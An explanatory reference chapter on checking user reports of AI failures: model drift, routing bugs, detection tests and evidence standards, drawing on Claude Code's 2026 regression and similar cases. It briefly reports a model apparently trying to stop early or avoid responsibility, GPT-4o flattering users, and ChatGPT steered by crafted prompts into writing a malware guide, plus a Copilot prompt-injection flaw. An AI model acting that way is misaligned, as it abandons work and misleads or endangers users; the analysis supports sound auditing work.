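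A failure that looks rare may be common under particular conditions. In Anthropic's 2025 bugs, for example, the chance of a bad answer depended on which server handled the request. If the first ten reruns don't reproduce the failure, trying the user's settings, the time of day when the failure occurred, or another account may be more useful than another hundred runs under the same conditions as those ten.

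Testers should report clean reruns as a count, such as "0 failures in 100 runs", instead of writing "could not reproduce". If a product answers a dosing question a thousand times a day, that result is still consistent with up to 30 wrong doses a day.

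## Was it the same system each time?

Reruns on different dates measure the same failure rate only if the product stayed the same. Even if the users in the invented example had made enough runs to rule out chance, they wouldn't know what had changed in Product A between 3 and 17 March. The best-documented recent case of such a change began with complaints from programmers.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

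Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers, which reads and edits files and runs commands to complete a task. In spring 2026 many users complained that it had become careless. The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, whom PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified as the senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. Laurenzo filed it on the tool's public issue page on 2 April, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, and said the tool had been unusable for complex engineering since its February updates.

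The same figures appear in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), an analysis that Claude itself wrote from the user's logs. It covers 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls, in which the model read a file, edited one or ran a command, between 30 January and 1 April. The main measure is how many files the model read for each edit it made, since a change to code the model hasn't read is more likely to break something.

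| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to a file that the model had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January – 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February – 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8–23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

This fall is too large to be chance, but the periods are not quite comparable. The percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and 15,000 in the last. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time. By early March the user was running five to ten or more, across ten projects, and some of the new work may have needed less reading. The analysis also reports that a script caught the model trying to stop early or avoid responsibility 173 times after 8 March and never before. The user wrote the script in response to that behaviour, so the earlier count of zero is weak evidence that the behaviour was new.

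The diagnosis was that Claude had begun to think less. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, and Claude Code used to save that text in the user's logs. The text disappeared from the logs between 5 and 12 March, which the analysis matched to the drop in quality. The analysis also used the length of a code attached to each block of reasoning to estimate that the reasoning had already shrunk by two thirds in late February.

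Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News, as bcherny, that the disappearance was "a UI-only change" that hid the reasoning without reducing it. But he named two other changes that would have affected how much the model thought. Opus 4.6, a new model that arrived on 9 February, set the length of its own thinking, and in early March Anthropic lowered the default "effort", a setting that trades thinking for speed.

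On 23 April Anthropic published its own findings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

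Anthropic lowered the effort setting because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality. It announced the change in a message inside the program, and Fortune (2026) reported that a spokesperson told critics the changelog listed it too. Many people missed both notices. One programmer who replied to Cherny had noticed only when the output "nosedived", and lost about a day's work.

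The bug came from an attempt to save money and time. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once. Instead it did so at every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly, because the missing text forced its servers to reprocess long conversations.

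The last change added two sentences to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested this change for several weeks without finding a problem. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus models.

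The users were right that quality had fallen, and the explanation based on the logs was partly right. Hiding the reasoning did no damage, but two of the three causes Anthropic identified involved the model reasoning less or losing its reasoning. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, concluded that the complaints were well founded but that the models themselves had not caused the problem. Anthropic also says that its API was unaffected.

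Anthropic's three causes don't explain everything in the logs, however. Files read per edit had fallen to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the earliest of the three causes. Opus 4.6 had come out just before the drop, so the user may have been comparing two models as well as two versions of a tool. There is some evidence that letting the model choose how long to think caused problems. After reading five transcripts from another dissatisfied user, Cherny wrote that every request was set to high effort, and that the model showed no reasoning on the turns where it made things up. He suspected the new method of allocating thinking, which is not among the three causes in Anthropic's post. Fortune's article on the post quoted a user who doubted that the company had fixed everything.

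### Why nobody could reproduce it

Each change would have misled someone trying to check a complaint. Users who had already picked an effort level would have noticed nothing on 4 March. The reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour, so a tester who opened a new conversation for every run, which is normally good practice, would never have seen it. The length limit arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone comparing 15 April with 17 April may have changed both the model and its instructions. Between 10 and 16 April, none of the three changes was active in an up-to-date copy of the program. A developer testing the models through the API would have found nothing wrong on any date.

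InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says the symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the tool and which features they relied on. From outside, such symptoms look much like many users each having unrelated bad luck.

Anthropic's engineers had the same difficulty. They began looking into the reports in early March, but at first couldn't tell them from the usual complaints, and neither their tests nor their own use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Many staff were using a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the problems harder to reproduce, and one of them hid the reasoning bug in most sessions even when engineers tried the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause of that bug. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback from inside the program or posted "specific, reproducible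 examples online" with making the fixes possible.

This strongly supports collecting user failure reports and shows what they need to contain. The complaint "Claude Code has got worse" could have referred to any of the three changes. A report that gave the program's version and the effort setting, and said that the session had been open since the previous day, would have pointed to one of them.

### Requests that went to the wrong place

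Users can also get different systems at the same moment. One of the three server bugs that degraded Claude in August and September 2025 sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer text. According to learn-anthropic, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's account, the bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers misdirected many more of them, and the share peaked at 16% two days later.

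If the system had routed each request independently, a tester who made ten runs in the worst hour would have had an 83% chance of reaching a faulty server at least once, compared with 8% in early August. But the routing was "sticky", so once a user had reached a faulty server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. In the extreme case, where all ten of a tester's runs went to the same kind of server, 84% of testers in the worst hour would have found nothing wrong and 16% would have had a faulty server answer every run, so accurate reports from the two groups would have contradicted each other.

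Anthropic also reported that around 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request misrouted, and that its routine tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Many users suspected the company of cutting quality at busy times to save money. Anthropic denied this in the passage that Willison quotes, attributing the problems to "infrastructure bugs alone".

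The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 involved a different kind of failure, in the component that chose between models. OpenAI describes GPT-5 in its system card as a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that picks between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and any explicit request to think hard. The router failed on launch day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that it had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025).

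Someone who posted a silly answer on 7 August and someone who got a good answer to the same prompt the next morning could therefore both have been right. Developers who called the reasoning model directly through the API didn't depend on the router. The repair also didn't restore the system that OpenAI had launched, because Altman announced changes to how the router selected a model, so a borderline question might now go to the other one. OpenAI was also continually retraining the router on signals such as how often users switched models manually, so its routing could change without any announcement.

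Even when a user selects a model by hand, a different one may answer. In August 2026 a subscriber complained on OpenAI's forum, in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), that requests for GPT-5.6 Pro were going to a much smaller model, GPT-5.5 mini. The evidence was in the browser's network log, which had one field for the requested model and another, "resolved_model_slug", for the model that answered. A second user in the thread said the app's label still named the larger model. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI's staff said that the company may limit access to some models because of "account activity", even for paying customers, and that it could not give details.

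The log field is useful whether or not these users' claims are right. Another forum thread, *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, shows that the field can also appear in the copy of their data that users can download. A failure report that quotes this field gives better evidence of which model answered than one that quotes the model menu.

Usage limits can also change which model a careful tester is using. According to OpenAI, Plus and Go users in mid-2026 got a mini version after sending 160 messages to GPT-5.5 within three hours. Nearly half of a 299-run test done in one sitting would therefore have gone to a different model.

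### Worse, or only different?

Disputes about drift go back at least to 2023, when many users felt that GPT-4 had declined. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI still offered to developers. When asked whether a number was prime, the March version answered correctly 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

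Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied within days in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime". After trying composite numbers, they concluded that the model had mostly changed its default guess. In the programming test, the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. These marks make code display neatly in a chat window but stop the text from running as a program, and the test didn't check whether the code inside them was correct.

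Their general point was that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability, since a model that no longer does something in response to one prompt may still do it in response to another. Chen and colleagues then revised their study to include equal numbers of primes and composites. Accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, and they traced part of the fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when told to. Always giving the same answer would score 50% on the new test, so the June version did about as well as a fixed guess, while the March version did much better. The critics were right about the original test, but users who relied on that prompt did get less accurate answers from the June version.

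A database of failures should track the model's behaviour, because a parent who reads "15 ml" isn't helped by a model that could convert teaspoons correctly under a better prompt. But unless someone has tested a range of prompts, the database should record that the answers changed, not that the model deteriorated. As the programming test shows, an apparent change may also come from the scoring.

### How outsiders can detect a change

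The most direct way to check whether a system has changed is to run fixed prompts on a schedule and keep the results. By January 2026, for example, the website MarginLab was running Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day and publishing the scores. Because the tests ran Claude Code itself and didn't just call the API, they could in principle catch faults in the harness as well as in the model.

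Fifty tasks a day are enough to catch a large fault. If the tool normally solves 60% of them, a fall to 40% would probably show up within two days. Small faults take much longer to detect. If the 3% drop from Anthropic's length limit meant a fall from 60% to 57%, detecting it reliably would take about 4,200 tasks under each version, or twelve weeks of daily tests. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. Daily testing also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, a product that never changed would seem to have changed about 18 times a year. Requiring two bad days in a row would reduce this to about one, but would delay the warning.

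Scores throw away most of what a model writes. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the full texts instead. The tester collects answers to the same prompts on two occasions, or from two providers, and asks whether answers from different batches are less alike than answers from the same batch. One measure of this is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

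Here x and x′ are two answers from the first batch, y and y′ are two from the second, E means the average, and k measures how similar two texts are, for example by counting the positions where their characters match. If nothing has changed, the result should be close to zero.

Suppose Product A's true failure rates on the invented medicine question were 60% on 3 March and 20% on 17 March. Let k be 1 when two answers give the same figure and 0 when they don't. Two answers from 3 March match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), two from 17 March match 68% of the time, and one from each date match 44% of the time. MMD² is therefore 0.52 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.32. To check whether chance could produce a gap this large, the tester shuffles the answers between the two dates many times and counts how often the shuffled batches differ at least as much.

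This test adds nothing to a simple count when answers are one word long. It is stronger with long answers to many prompts, where a change of model affects the wording in ways that nobody would think to score. Gao and colleagues tried it on models they had deliberately altered, for instance by compressing the weights. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. They then examined 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released.

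The method is poor at catching intermittent faults. If a share s of requests goes to a different system, MMD² shrinks to s² times its full value. At the peak of the 2025 routing bug, when s was 0.16 for Sonnet 4, MMD² would have been about a fortieth of its full value. In early August, when s was 0.008, it would have been less than a ten-thousandth. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods of auditing providers that secretly substitute models. It likewise found that tests based on text alone work poorly when the provider swaps only some of the requests or uses a lightly compressed copy.

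Token probabilities reveal much more. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* requests a single token at a time and compares the average probabilities over many requests, which cancels out most of the fluctuation between identical requests. This method could detect one step of further training and cost about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. But it works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, and chat apps don't. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids the need for them by searching for prompts on which a model's two most likely tokens are almost tied, so that even a tiny change in the weights can change which one it outputs. This works best at low temperatures, which Anthropic's newer models don't allow.

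A dishonest provider could also recognise an auditor's prompts and send them to the genuine model. The rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues (2025) is designed to prevent this by using queries that look like ordinary traffic. However, it requires an authentic copy of the model for comparison, so it doesn't work for closed models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

| Method | What the tester needs | Main weakness |
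|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks every day | Access to the product and a way to score answers | Slow to detect small changes |
| Comparing batches of text | Saved answers from both dates | Weak when only some requests change |
| Tracking token probabilities | An API that reveals them | Cannot test a chat app |
| Nearly tied prompts | A search for suitable prompts, and a low temperature | Shows that the model changed, but not whether it got worse |

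None of these methods can sample a product's past behavior, so someone who begins testing Product A after reading the first user's post has no sample from before it. The first user can help by saving all ten answers in full instead of only the score of 6. If the second user does the same, differences in the wording, length and layout of the answers may show that the product changed even when the counts don't. But a chat app's hidden instructions often include the current date, so some wording may differ between days only because the date changed.

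### What a date and time can establish

A date lets other people match a report to a known event, sometimes long afterwards. One of Anthropic's 2025 bugs corrupted answers from Opus 4 on 25–28 August and from Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September, according to InfoQ (2025). A garbled Opus 4 answer from 27 August fits that bug, while one from 30 August needs another explanation. Nobody outside the company could have known this at the time. The first of the bugs began on 5 August, but Anthropic only discovered on 12 September that one of them had also affected Opus 3, and it published its full account on 17 September. A database should therefore be able to attach a later explanation to an old report.

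The hour, the time zone and the program's version, if it has one, are also worth recording. The hour and time zone matter because GPT-5's router was down for only part of a day. The version matters because programs can change daily and users may not update right away. Claude Code's changelog shows version 2.1.113 on 17 April and 2.1.114 on 18 April. Someone who hadn't updated for two weeks could still have had a bug that Anthropic had already fixed, but the date alone would have suggested that they had the fix.

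A precise time still doesn't identify the system, because companies often introduce changes gradually. In benvanik's logs, the share of reasoning blocks with hidden text rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 25% on 7 March, 58% on 8 March and over 99% by 10 March. On 8 March, one person was getting both versions. That change affected only what users saw, but a company can release a more consequential one in the same way. Anthropic has promised gradual rollouts for any future change to Claude Code that might make it less capable. This should limit the damage from mistakes, but it will make the date of a report less informative.

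The product may also have changed on a date when no change or incident was recorded. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access*, a model may be temporarily unavailable even when the company's status page lists no incident. Some changes affect only certain users. On 18 March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the model that paying users got after reaching their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which didn't affect anyone who stayed below it.

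### Dated versions of a model

Developers can partly avoid this problem because several companies let them request a fixed version of a model by name, often with a date in it, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06. If a developer reports a failure in a dated version, others can test that same version until the company retires it. Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June versions, and their critics could check the result, only because OpenAI still offered both.

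A dated model name specifies the weights but not the machines that run them. Sonnet 4's full name in the API included the date 14 May 2025, but the routing bug still affected it. The name also doesn't cover whatever an app adds around the model. During the Claude Code episode, the models worked normally through the API, but the program that most complaints were about did not.

That limitation can help locate the cause of a change. Suppose a developer had put the medicine question to a dated version of the first developer's model a few hundred times on both 3 and 17 March (another invented case). If the failure rate fell in Product A but not in the dated version, the cause would lie in Product A's instructions, settings, tools or routing, or in a new model behind the old label. If it fell in both, a change on the servers would be a better guess. Users of Product A can't make this comparison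 themselves, because the app offers only its current version. They would need a developer who had started testing before the answer changed.

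## Is the evidence genuine, and what caused the failure?

Counting runs and checking dates is wasted effort if the user who first reported the failure fabricated the AI's answer. In May 2024, soon after Google began putting AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above its search results, social media filled with screenshots of bad summaries, some real and many forged.

Google's response, which Quartz attributes to vice president Liz Reid and dates to 30 May, confirmed a few of the reported failures and denied others. In *AI Overviews*, Google accepts that the feature told people to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza, advice that came from a discussion forum. It also accepts that the feature answered "How many rocks should I eat?" using satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. But Google said that overviews with dangerous advice about leaving dogs in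 cars, smoking while pregnant and depression "never appeared".

An answer's absurdity was therefore a poor guide to whether it was real. Journalists also had trouble telling real answers from fake ones. Alongside the glue and rocks answers, Quartz described an overview that suggested a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. By Google's account, that overview must have been fake.

Google advised anyone who saw such a screenshot to run the search themselves. That is good advice soon after a failure appears, but by the time Google gave it, the company had already made more than a dozen technical changes, restricted which searches trigger an overview, and removed some answers. A reader who searched on 31 May and found nothing wrong couldn't tell whether the screenshot was fake or the failure had been fixed. Google's logs could have settled individual cases, but its post included no log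 data for outsiders to check.

### What each form of proof rules out

Users can document a failure in several ways. In rough order of strength:

| Form of proof | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Recollection | Very little | Misreading, a bad memory or invention |
| Screenshot | A bad memory for the wording | Altered text; missing earlier messages |
| Screen recording | Simple image editing | A page altered before the recording; hidden settings |
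| Share link | Retyping of the answer by the user | Staged prompts; hidden instructions and memory |
| Exported session | Loss of some of the context | Editing, because the user holds the file |
| API log | Unknown app instructions and memory | Editing; conditions that differ from the app's |
| Provider log | Forgery by the user | Missing data or selective disclosure by the company |

A user can forge a screenshot without editing an image. Web browsers include tools that let anyone change the text on a page, so a user could change "5 ml" to "15 ml" and then take a screenshot. Experts who looked for signs of image editing would find none. A recording in which the user reloads the page before showing the answer rules out this kind of edit, but browser add-ons can alter a page each time it loads.

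Exported sessions and API logs contain more detail than share links but are easier to tamper with, since anyone can change them in a text editor. Comparing two forms of evidence can help reveal changes. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* says that a user's data export lists each shared link's ID next to the conversation's ID. An editor could use these IDs to match the link to the exported conversation, then compare the wording in the file with that on OpenAI's site.

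A provider's log is the hardest evidence for a user to fake, but the provider may delete it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and kept detected violations of its usage policies for up to two years. It also notes that OpenAI can find the matching log if a user includes a conversation ID in their feedback. If Product A's maker had a 30-day policy, the first user would have until 2 April to send the ID of the 3 March conversation.

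### What share links leave out

Shaffer Shane and colleagues treated share links as highly reliable evidence in their study of posts on X, because such links "cannot be doctored or faked". This is mostly true of the words of the answer, which are on the provider's own website, but the context can be doctored or faked.

In 2025, the security company Kaspersky found paid Google advertisements that led Mac users to a genuine shared conversation on ChatGPT's website. The conversation looked like an installation guide for OpenAI's Atlas browser, but anyone who followed it installed software that steals data. According to Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025), the attackers had used crafted prompts to get ChatGPT to write the guide, then cleaned up the earlier dialogue before sharing it. A real link to text that ChatGPT had written therefore gave visitors a false impression of where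 the guide came from.

In another invented case, someone could stage the medicine error the same way by telling Product A that a teaspoon holds 15 ml in a certain game, asking the question, and sharing only the last answer. ChatGPT lets users limit a shared link to a single response, and Gemini lets them limit it to one prompt and its response.

Even an honest user's link omits a lot:

| | ChatGPT, personal account | Claude, individual plans | Gemini |
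|---|---|---|---|
| Not shown | Custom instructions and memory sources | Attached files and raw data from some connected tools | Instructions for a "Gem" (a customised assistant), unless the user adds them |
| Later messages | Added only if the user updates the link | Added only if the user updates the snapshot | Not added |
| When the link stops working | When the user deletes the link, the conversation or the account | When the user turns it off | After six months by default, or earlier if the user deletes part of the chat |

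The Claude column draws on Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* and the Gemini column on an undated Google help page. OpenAI's list of what a shared conversation can contain includes messages, images and files, but not the model that answered. Anthropic's description of its links doesn't mention the model either. A share link may therefore omit what other people most need to rerun the conversation.

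A shared conversation may also fail to show what personal information ChatGPT used. When ChatGPT draws on such information, it may list sources below the answer, such as an earlier chat or a connected email. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that this list may be incomplete and that shared links don't include it. A user can take a separate screenshot of the list. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* says that people who open a shared link can't see the user's custom instructions, but that the user's data export contains them.

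These omissions have made real reports hard to judge. In *A bug or Custom instruction?*, an older thread on OpenAI's forum, someone asked about a shared chat in which ChatGPT had apparently stopped debugging code to insult the user in Turkish, then denied it. The user could have caused the insult with a custom instruction. Someone replied that ChatGPT put a notice at the top of any shared chat that used custom instructions, and that this chat had no notice. If that was right, custom instructions didn't cause the insult, but something ChatGPT remembered from earlier chats still could have, and the notice wouldn't show that.

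Links can also disappear while people are still arguing about them. A database editor could preserve a shared ChatGPT conversation by continuing it, which creates a private copy in the editor's own account. Deleting the original link doesn't remove that copy. Claude's links are view-only, so the editor would have to save or archive the page.

### Signed answers

Providers could make most forgeries detectable by signing answers. The provider's software would compute a short code, called a hash, from the prompt, the answer, the time and the model version, and sign it with a secret key. Anyone could then check the signature with the matching public key. If the user changed 5 to 15, the check would fail because the hash would no longer match.

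The signature would have to cover everything the model received, or a user could still hide earlier messages. The provider could keep its system prompt private by signing a hash of it, and two users with the same hash would know that their assistants had the same system prompt. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions such a signature in its guidance on share links.

Ordinary web encryption can't prove that a saved transcript is genuine. Once a connection is open, the browser and the server share the same secret keys, so a user could have written the server's half of the transcript. The TLSNotary protocol avoids this problem by having a third party take part in the connection while it is open. That would work for planned reruns, but not for a parent who unexpectedly gets an answer with a wrong dose and has no third party standing by. A signature also wouldn't reveal that a user had staged the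 failure through memory or custom instructions unless it covered them too.

### Three kinds of cause

Suppose that the record is genuine. Finding out why Product A went wrong is a separate job, and Ezell and colleagues propose a method based on the investigation of accidents in aviation and other dangerous industries. They wrote it for AI agents, but most of it applies to chatbots too. It treats a failure as the end of a chain with three kinds of cause:

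- **System factors** are the same wherever people use the product. They include the training data, the training method, the system prompt and the software around the model.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with false information.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the system handles the task. It may overlook an input, misinterpret it, choose badly, or carry out a good choice incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use the term for observable behaviour and don't assume that an AI system thinks as people do.

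Each suspected cause requires different evidence. For the medicine error, the possibilities include these (all invented):

| Possible cause | Kind | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The training data often confuses teaspoons with tablespoons | System | Training records and the change log for the model |
| The system prompt contains a faulty conversion table | System | The system prompt in use on 3 March |
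| A web page gives the wrong figure | Contextual | The text that the search tool returned |
| The model treats "teaspoon" as "tablespoon" | Cognitive | Its written reasoning, if that reflects how it reached the answer |

A failure can have more than one of these causes. A bad web page might supply the wrong figure, the surrounding software might fail to filter it out, and the model might accept it despite having learned the correct figure. Ezell and colleagues would record all three causes, because different people can fix them.

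Companies hold most of the evidence. Microsoft's public notices about the Copilot flaw with a CVE number explain what the attack did, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether the model had failed to distinguish the attacker's hidden commands from the user's requests, or had recognised the commands and obeyed them anyway. They want incident reports to state the exact model and system version, settings such as temperature, and the tools involved, with private details removed from any logs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also calls for preserving organisational records, such as who approved a change and which safeguards were in place. If someone at Product A's maker had approved a faulty conversion table without testing it, only those records would show it.

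### Changing one layer at a time

Users without access to company records can still narrow down the cause by changing one layer at a time and comparing failure rates. This table shows what each test should find under four explanations of the medicine error, if only one of them is true:

| Test | The user's personal settings | Product A's own instructions | The shared weights | The shared servers |
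|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A with memory and custom instructions off | Fewer errors | No change | No change | No change |
| Product B | Fewer errors | Fewer errors | No change | No change |
| The same model through the API, with no system prompt | Fewer errors | Fewer errors | No change | No change |
| The same weights on another company's servers | Fewer errors | Fewer errors | No change | Fewer errors |
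| Product C | Fewer errors | Fewer errors | Fewer errors | Fewer errors |

Every explanation in the table predicts Product C's good result, 1 wrong answer in 10, so that result doesn't help us choose between them. Product B's result, 5 wrong answers in 10, is more useful. It fits a fault in the shared weights or servers, and is evidence against a fault in the first user's settings or Product A's instructions.

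The invented results don't prove that the model is responsible. A and B might both have looked up the same bad web page, or their makers might have copied the same faulty conversion table. With only ten runs each, chance could also explain much of the gap between B and C. The results give dates only for Product A. If someone tested Product B in January and Product C in April, the comparison changed the date as well as the product.

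A better test would alternate between the products on the same day, with at least 30 runs of each. Repeating it on 17 March would help even more. If B's failure rate had fallen along with A's, the most likely reason would be a change to something the products share. If only A had improved, its maker had probably changed something of its own. That still wouldn't rule out a fault in the model's weights, because the maker could have added a calculator to work around it.

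ChatGPT users can easily run the first test in the table by opening a temporary chat and selecting "Unpersonalized" before typing anything. This leaves out existing memories, custom instructions and plugins, though OpenAI says limited safety information may still apply in rare, high-risk situations.

The API test is less precise because it removes several layers at once. If the errors disappear, the cause could be the system prompt, the search tool, a setting or the route. The tester can then add layers back one at a time, starting with the system prompt if the company publishes it. Using a dated model name helps keep the weights the same throughout.

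Ezell and colleagues describe two cases from spring 2025 that show when this works. In May, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI traced this to a system prompt change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Anyone who had sent the same questions to the model without that prompt would probably have seen normal answers, which would have pointed to the system prompt as the cause.

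The other case was harder. On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model began to flatter its users. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had caused the problem in combination. Testing one change at a time can miss a fault of this kind. Combined causes can also mislead a tester who removes layers. If the medicine error needed both a certain memory and a certain system prompt, removing either would stop it, and two testers could each conclude they had found the cause. They would have to test all four combinations, with and without each, to see that the error needed both.

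### How sure does anyone need to be?

The answer depends on what people will do with the report, because mistakes have different costs. If F is the cost of acting on a false report and M is the cost of ignoring a true one, acting makes sense when the probability that the report is true exceeds

F / (F + M)

Suppose ignoring a real dosing fault would cost Product A's maker 49 times as much as a wasted check (an invented ratio). An engineer should then investigate any report with more than a 2% chance of being true. A claim with only a prompt and a time is often enough for an **alert**, and companies that insist on more would miss many real faults. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

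Listing a report in a public database requires more evidence, since other people will count and quote it. Atherton and McGregor's guide for the AI Incident Database requires at least one source that clearly supports the date, system, mechanism and harm, but it doesn't require proof of a technical defect or of unlawful conduct by the developer. The database's but-for test for causation is similarly modest.

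Axis Intelligence's LLM Production Incident Tracker recently fell short of its own standard when it included *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal that the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026. The defence brief cited two cases that don't exist. The lawyer couldn't explain them but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief. The court removed the citations and referred the lawyer for possible discipline without deciding where they had come from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the tracker included the case among 48 documented incidents. The entry accurately described the lawyer's denial but listed the AI system as generative AI.

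Axis's published rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin. Its screening includes a check in which a model must quote the document exactly, but an exact quotation can still fail to support the label attached to it. Nobody outside Axis knows whether a model, a simpler rule or a human editor accepted this entry. The tracker's menu showed a total of 47, so a correction may already have been under way.

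A lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI was absent either. *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal that the Nebraska Supreme Court decided in March 2026, involved numerous nonexistent or inaccurate citations. At a hearing in February, the husband's lawyer denied using AI and said he had uploaded a working draft by mistake. The justices were not convinced, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). VinciWorks' *When AI lies* reports that he admitted days later that he had used it, and the court suspended him indefinitely.

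Two lawyers before the same court gave similar denials, and one was false. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who tracks AI errors in court filings, had counted more than 1,200 cases by April, so AI is a reasonable first suspicion when a citation turns out to be fictitious. But those cases don't establish what happened in this one. Another tracker, Legal AI Governance, handles the uncertainty better in its entry for *Prososki v. Regan*, where the field for the AI tool lists both the lawyer's denial and the other side's allegation. The same format would suit *State v. Smith*, with a clear label for cases in which AI use is unproven, so that they aren't counted as confirmed failures. Editors would also have to update the field when someone confesses.

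A database needs evidence about the cause before it names a company as responsible. An editor who considers a false accusation three times as bad as a missed one should be at least 75% sure. A good record of the answer is enough to identify Product B as the app that displayed the wrong dose, but blaming its maker, or the developer of its model, requires the comparisons described above or the companies' own records. If a database kept "where it happened" and "who was at fault" in separate fields, it could publish the first while the second is still undecided.

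The proof needed for **legal liability** depends on the claim and the country. In a US civil case, the person suing usually has to show that their account is more likely true than not. That threshold is lower than the 75% above, but a court can hear both sides and order a company to produce its logs, which an editor can't do.

How a user obtained an answer can become a central dispute. In December 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and gave examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. Ezell and colleagues cite the newspaper's finding as an example of a failure caused by training data. OpenAI replied in February 2024, in a motion to dismiss parts of the case, that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug, and fed the model portions of the articles it wanted back. The *Times* answered that it had only prompted the model with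 the opening words or sentences of its articles.

The outputs could be genuine under either account. One long passage that wasn't in the prompt is strong evidence that the model had memorised the articles, however many attempts it took. But estimating how often ordinary readers would get an article free from ChatGPT requires knowing the number of attempts and the wording of the prompts. If a user keeps only the successful examples, the company can easily challenge the evidence.

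### Five levels of evidence

The following scale is this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard. It describes how much support a report has. A database could display each report's level beside its entry.

| Level | What the record contains | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asserted | A user's description, with nothing to inspect | Someone says that a failure happened |
| 2. Shown | The prompt and answer, in a form that others can inspect | It happened once, if the record is genuine |
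| 3. Repeated by the reporter | Every run by the same person, including the correct answers | A rough failure rate under that person's conditions |
| 4. Repeated independently | At least one failure that an unconnected person obtained, with that person's full count | The failure is not confined to one account |
| 5. Cause confirmed | Comparisons or company records that identify the faulty layer | What needs repair, and who is responsible for it |

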